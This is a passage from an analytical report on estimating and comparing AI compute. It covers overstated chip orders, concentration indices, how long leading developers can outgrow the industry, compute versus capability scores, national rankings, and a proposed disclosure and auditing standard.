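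Buyers may also order more than they expect to use. Suppose a developer needs one gigawatt and isn't sure which of three cloud companies will finish building first. It reserves a gigawatt with each and plans to cancel two of the contracts. If every cloud company orders chips and applies for a grid connection, suppliers and power companies will see demand for three gigawatts. Buyers are more tempted to do this during a shortage, so orders can overstate need the most when planners are most worried about running out.

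How much money a buyer has put at risk can help separate firm orders from speculative ones. Some of SK Hynix's customers have reportedly offered to pay for the machines that would make their memory. A company that makes such an offer probably expects to use the memory, although it could be wrong about its future sales.

Even firm contracts can lead to double counting. Google was to resell CoreWeave chips to OpenAI, for example, so the same chips could be counted in both deals. A building's owner and its power supplier may also announce contracts for the same gigawatt. Contracts also cover different periods, and much of the 14.8 gigawatts Anthropic has signed for will take years to arrive.

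Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given task, and a forecast that ignores them will be too high. In the example of 10 million workers, a new model that did the same work with half the FLOP per token would cut the need from 7,800 H100e to 3,900. But people also tend to use more tokens when each one costs less. If workers used 50% more tokens, the need would be 5,850 H100e. If they used three times as many, it would be 11,700, which is 50% more than before the improvement.

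So far, AI use seems to have grown faster than efficiency has reduced the need for chips, since Sevilla found that demand for tokens was growing faster than the capacity to produce them. This could change once most people who can benefit from agents use them. Until then, planners who account for better algorithms should also account for people using AI more as it gets cheaper.

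## What benchmarking companies and countries could reveal

Benchmarking means comparing companies or countries on a common measure. Estimates of AI compute can already show how concentrated ownership is and roughly how long the leading developers can keep growing faster than the industry, but not yet which developer makes the best use of its chips. The best-known country rankings barely count AI chips.

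### Who owns compute and who uses it

Measuring how concentrated AI compute is requires knowing each large company's share of the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that the five American hyperscalers owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Google alone owned about 25%. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

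Competition authorities often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal companies score 1,000. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800. Google's 25% share contributes 625 points and Meta's share of almost 12% contributes about 135. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together have about 34%, which adds 400 to 650 points depending on how it is divided among them. Including the smaller owners, the total is between 1,150 and 1,550.

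Use was much less concentrated than ownership. By the estimates given earlier, OpenAI had about 11% of the 16 million H100e in operation, Google DeepMind 10%, Anthropic 7%, Meta's laboratory 6% and SpaceXAI 4%. The squares of these shares sum to only about 330 points. Even if every other user had as much compute as SpaceXAI, the total would stay below 600, or about 850 if only 12 million H100e were running.

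A developer that wants a million H100e can therefore ask only a few companies, which have many possible customers. But the index was designed for markets, and much of this compute isn't for sale. Google and Meta keep a large part of theirs for their own products, so the market for rented chips could be more or less concentrated than ownership as a whole.

### How long the leading developers can outgrow the industry

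A developer's compute can grow faster than the world's only while the developer has a small share of it. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic alone used 15% to 20%. If growth rates stay constant, the share changes like this:

share after *t* years = share today × (developers' growth ÷ world growth)ᵗ

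In Epoch AI's example, the top two developers start with 20% of the world's AI compute. Their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, so their share grows by a third each year. It doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five.

The result depends heavily on the growth rates. The world's capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, a little slower than in Epoch AI's example. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Because rental prices have risen this year, their compute may not be growing any faster than their spending.

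| Starting share | Developers' yearly growth | World's yearly growth | Time to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (top two) | 4-fold | 3-fold | 4.8 years |
| 20% (top two) | 4-fold | 2.6-fold | 3.2 years |
| 20% (top two) | 3-fold | 2.6-fold | 9.7 years |
| 38% (top five) | 4-fold | 3-fold | 2.6 years |

Once the developers use nearly all the available compute, their growth has to slow unless the total supply grows faster. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold annual growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year, even as chips improve. If each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year, spending has to grow by a factor of 4 ÷ 1.3, or about 3.1. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $3.1 trillion in 2028 and $9.5 trillion in 2029, which is a little under a tenth of what the world economy now produces. Epoch AI concludes that this could happen only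 if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

The limit would probably start to constrain the developers well before 80%. Many of the remaining chips are committed under long contracts or earn their owners a lot of money. Meta attributes much of a 30% rise in time spent on Instagram videos to better AI recommendations, so it would want a high price for the chips that produce them. A developer can still buy out another user, as Anthropic did when it rented Colossus 1, but it has to offer more than the chips earn now.

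OpenAI's plans point to slower growth. It expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, and if that means 12 by the end of the year, its power capacity will grow about 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold in 2024 and 2025. AI 2027 forecast that the two or three largest developers would each have 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027. OpenAI had 11% at the end of 2025, so its share would have to grow by a factor of 1.17 to 1.35 a year to reach that range.

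Slower growth wouldn't mean that progress stops, because developers can train new models even on a fixed amount of compute.

### Compute beside capability

A developer that matches its rivals' models with fewer chips presumably uses its chips better. Testing this requires estimates of each developer's compute and a common score for their models. The next table combines the compute estimates for the end of 2025 with Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores that Epoch AI published for one 2025 model from each of four developers. The ranges are 90% intervals.

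| Developer | Compute (million H100e) | Model and release date | ECI score | Score adjusted to 10 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | o3-pro, 10 June | 148.8 (146.9–153.7) | 148.8 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 17 June | 146.2 (143.7–149.4) | 145.9 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November | 149.9 (146.6–152.6) | 143.5 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 (0.59–0.79) | Grok 4, 9 July | 147.4 (144.6–150.0) | 146.3 |

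Anthropic has the highest score with about two thirds of OpenAI's compute, but this doesn't by itself show that it is more efficient, because its model came out more than five months after OpenAI's. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a model released in late November should score about 6 points higher than one from early June. The last column subtracts this trend, and Anthropic drops from first place to last. OpenAI and Google also released stronger models later in the year, so choosing other models would change the order again.

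Dividing each company's score by its compute doesn't give a useful measure of efficiency. The scores differ by less than 3%, while OpenAI has 2.7 times as much compute as SpaceXAI, so the ratio would just rank the companies from least compute to most, with SpaceXAI as the most efficient. ECI points also have no natural zero, so a ratio of points to chips has no clear meaning.

The figures in the compute column are also for the wrong date. If OpenAI's compute grew steadily during 2025, it had only about 820,000 H100e in the middle of the year, when it released o3-pro, and even less while it was training the model.

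Much of this compute served customers and did not help develop the next model. OpenAI spent about half of its compute budget on research in 2025, and Anthropic spent more than two thirds in the first half of 2026. If the same shares applied to their chips at the end of 2025, OpenAI would have had about 870,000 H100e for research and Anthropic about 790,000. OpenAI's lead would then be 10%, compared with 46% for total compute, but the uncertainty in both estimates is much larger than 10%.

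Even with perfect dates and research shares, the effect might be too small to detect. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute raises a score by 10 ECI points. OpenAI's compute advantage over SpaceXAI would then add about 4 points, and each score is uncertain by about 3 points in either direction.

Luck matters too, because the lead changes often. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after March 2023 and that no model since has led for as long. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. A comparison made on a single day therefore partly favors whichever company released a model most recently. Averaging each developer's distance from the best score over a year or more would be fairer.

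So these figures support a ranking by compute, at least of OpenAI over Anthropic and Anthropic over SpaceXAI, but not a ranking by efficiency. Comparing developers with larger differences in compute would test efficiency better, and Chinese developers are the obvious candidates. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that the best model anyone can download, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, is six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity skills. If Z.ai has a small fraction of OpenAI's compute, being that close would be strong evidence of efficiency or of successful copying. But Epoch AI has so far estimated compute use only for the largest American developers.

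### Where countries fall short

The Tony Blair Institute compares countries to show governments what limits their access to compute. In sub-Saharan Africa, the obstacle is often electricity. The region has about as many servers as Spain, and countries there have an average of 87 power cuts a year, compared with one in North America. In Britain, the institute puts much of the blame on planning rules. Britain installed 127 megawatts of data-centre capacity in 2024, compared with 274 in Germany and 161 in Finland, which has about a twelfth of Britain's population.

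A server count can change for reasons that have little to do with computing power. Switzerland, Ireland and the Netherlands are replacing many ordinary servers with fewer, more expensive ones built for AI. To detect this, the institute divides the forecast growth in server revenue by the forecast growth in the number of servers. If revenue grows 30% a year and the number of servers 3%, the ratio is 10, which suggests that buyers are moving to more powerful machines. All three countries have ratios above 10, while Britain's is 3.1. The institute therefore doubts that upgrading explains why Britain's server count fell from 2.95 million to 2.7 million. It expects server counts to become less useful as more countries upgrade.

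Changes in rank are harder to interpret. Poland rose three places to 14th in the 2024 edition, and it did add supercomputers and servers. But the institute also replaced seven of its indicators with four new ones that year, including clean energy and demand for AI skills, so a country could have moved up or down without any change in its compute.

Stanford University's ranking covers AI more broadly. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, describe how it combines 42 indicators for 36 countries. They group the indicators into eight "pillars", such as research, education and infrastructure. Each indicator first becomes a score from 0 to 100:

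score = (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value) × 100

A pillar's score is the weighted average of its indicators, and a country's final score is the weighted average of its pillar scores. For 2023, the United States scored 70, China 40 and the United Kingdom 27.

Only the infrastructure pillar deals with compute, and none of its four indicators counts AI chips. The indicators are exports of semiconductor parts, the number of Top500 supercomputers, their combined speed, and internet speed.

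The Top500 results for November 2022, when China led by number of machines and the United States by combined speed, show how weights can decide a rank. If the lowest value is zero, the formula gives these scores:

| | Number of machines | Combined speed | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 78 | 100 | 89 |
| China | 100 | 25 | 62.5 |

The United States leads on these two indicators unless the number of machines gets more than about 78% of the weight, so its lead is fairly robust. A small change in the weights can reverse the order of countries with closer scores.

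The tool's default weights are the median of those chosen by four senior members of the Stanford team, who gave less weight to pillars with poor data, such as education. Anyone can change the weights on the website to see whether a country's rank changes.

Each score also depends on the leading country's value, and adjusting the weights can't fix this. If the leader doubles its supercomputing speed and another country's stays the same, the second country's score halves. When a country's data are missing, Fattorini and colleagues fill in the median of the other countries, so a government that reports nothing can get a better score than one that reports a low figure. The score also misses machines that owners keep off the Top500, and the Tony Blair Institute says that China now refuses to declare new supercomputers.

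A combined score can hide a country's weaknesses. Britain came third in Stanford's ranking, helped by the highest scores for both education and policy, even though the institute found that it was losing servers and building data centres more slowly than its peers during the same period. A minister who saw only the overall rank would have had no reason to look at planning rules, so the separate indicators are more useful than the total for deciding what to fix. Neither source compares a country's compute with what its users need.

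### What a reporting standard would contain

OpenAI's disclosure of its power capacity is the best that any leading developer has given over several years, so its gaps are a good guide to what a standard should require.

| Item | What OpenAI disclosed for the end of 2025 | Effect of what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | 1.9 gigawatts, with no list of chips | 1.34 million H100e if all the chips were Hoppers, 2.36 million if all were GB200s |
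| Date | End of the year | None |
| Scope | Not whether the figure covers whole sites or includes Microsoft's chips | Just over 1 million H100e if it covers whole sites; up to 25% more compute if Microsoft's chips should count |
| Owned or used | Capacity it uses, nearly all rented | None |
| Operational share | Not stated | Analysts have to assume that all of it was running |
| Purpose | Not stated | Analysts have to infer the research share from spending |
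| Margin of error | Rounded to 0.1 gigawatts | Less than 3% |

The same rounding matters more for the end-of-2023 figure. OpenAI reported 0.2 gigawatts, which could have been anything from 0.15 to 0.25, an error of up to 25%.

A complete report could be short. Suppose a company states that it was renting 400,000 GB200s and 200,000 TPUv7s on 31 December, and that 90% of each were running. It adds that 60% of its capacity went to research that quarter, and that its chip counts are accurate to within 2% and exclude chips its cloud partners use to run its models. Anyone could then calculate that it had about 1.47 million H100e, of which 1.33 million were operational and roughly 800,000 were used for research.

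The standard would also need a rule for shared ownership. Epoch AI notes that data-centre developers and outside investors own part of some of xAI's sites and will own part of Hyperion, which Meta is building. If two partners each reported all of a shared site, its chips would be counted twice. Reporting the controlling company and each partner's share would prevent this. National totals would also require companies to report the country where the chips are and the home countries of their owner and user.

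The purpose of the compute is the hardest item to report because it requires internal records like those Dean and Larsen propose. A first version of the standard could leave it out and still fill most of the gaps in the table.

### From proposals to practice

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) argued that even developers who wanted to be open about compute couldn't report it in a comparable form, because their calculations mixed different precisions and chips, and many projects started from models someone else had already trained. It proposed that at least one AI laboratory account for the compute of a single project in great detail, to find out whether a reporting standard was practical.

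They also described how an auditor could use such accounts. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s for 90 days and reports that its new model took 80 million chip-hours. The chips were available for 216 million chip-hours, so the auditor can ask what the company did with the other 136 million. The company may have used them to serve customers, or for a related project that it hadn't mentioned.

Brundage and colleagues did not want to require full accounts from everyone, because the work has costs and nobody knew how useful the results would be. But they thought a standard could spread quickly, since a few very large data centres did a growing share of the computing.

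Whittlestone and Clark (2021) suggested in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that governments track what share of the key inputs to AI each organisation controls, including computing power and the means to produce it. This would show regulators which organisations they might need to regulate. Unusually heavy use of compute could also give early warning that an organisation was about to build a very capable system. And if the cost of important experiments rose tenfold or a hundredfold, science funders would know that academics needed larger grants.

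They wanted governments to do much of this themselves, partly because indexes run by think tanks and companies may not last. They worried that a measurement office might have no connection to real decisions, so they recommended starting with small projects that a particular department had asked for.

They expected officials to learn how much compute a model took from research papers, and they said governments should not seek privileged access to companies' internal information. Leading developers have since stopped publishing these details, so a government that followed their plan today would know no more about a model's compute than any other outsider.

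Governments have adopted only parts of these proposals. The EU's AI Act requires developers to document the training compute of individual models, the OECD has a method for tracking which AI chips cloud companies offer in each country, and China publishes a national total but doesn't make clear how it measures it. Meta's paper on Llama 3.1 came close to giving the detailed account of one project that the 2020 report asked for, but it didn't cover the experiments that led to the model. Anthropic has published how much of its research compute went to safety in one week. No common standard covers companies' total compute. The most complete comparison comes from Epoch AI, which can't require anyone to answer its questions.

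### Objections to comparing compute

Many researchers doubt that compute is a good measure of how capable an AI system is. Epoch AI gives the example of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose score on a mathematics competition for school students rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that took only a fifth as much compute as pre-training. Access to tools also considerably improved the results of OpenAI's o3 without any extra training. Epoch AI still considers compute figures useful because companies decide roughly how much compute to use before training starts, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and it can be compared between organisations. The figures are good enough for choosing which companies to examine or planning their electricity supply, but not for ranking AI systems by capability.

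Companies also worry about their trade secrets, and governments may not want to reveal how much compute their own laboratories have. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged both concerns and suggested that independent auditors could see figures that the public doesn't.

Publishing compute figures late would also help. OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold in 2025, so rivals could not have judged its current capacity well from a year-old figure, but researchers could still have used that figure to correct their estimates of past growth. Secrecy protects companies less than they might hope, since OpenAI had already estimated Anthropic's capacity.

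Rankings can also change what people buy. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) summarises a talk by Rachel Thomas of the University of San Francisco about Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. If a ranking used H100e per person, a government could spend $1 billion on a data centre, gain about 20,000 H100e and move up the ranking even if researchers hardly used the data centre. If a ranking used the number of servers, a government would rank higher by keeping old servers than by replacing them with fewer, faster ones.

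Whittlestone and Clark proposed ranking AI products by qualities such as fairness, so that companies would compete to improve those qualities. That makes sense for fairness, which people want for its own sake, but compute is a cost, and more of it is useful only if someone has work for it. Thomas recommended combining numbers with qualitative information. For compute, publishing how much of the time chips are in use and who has access to them would make an idle data centre look less impressive. Leaving out an overall rank would also give governments less to compete over.

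Finally, someone has to check what companies report, and outsiders can already do part of this. For example, Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips would draw about 1.2 gigawatts. If half of Anthropic's estimated 1.4 gigawatts went to Trainium2s, Anthropic was using about 58% of Amazon's chips. Epoch AI considers this plausible, since Anthropic is by far the largest outside customer for the chip. If the result had been 150%, at least one of the figures would have been wrong.

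This kind of check is much better at catching companies that overreport their compute than those that underreport it. A developer trying to impress investors can't claim more chips than the manufacturers have sold. A developer that wants to avoid a regulator's attention could leave out 100,000 H100s, and outsiders would probably assume those chips belonged to one of the many smaller owners nobody has counted. To find the missing chips, an auditor would need delivery records from the chip makers and rental records from the cloud companies, which show where each large batch went and who is paying for it.
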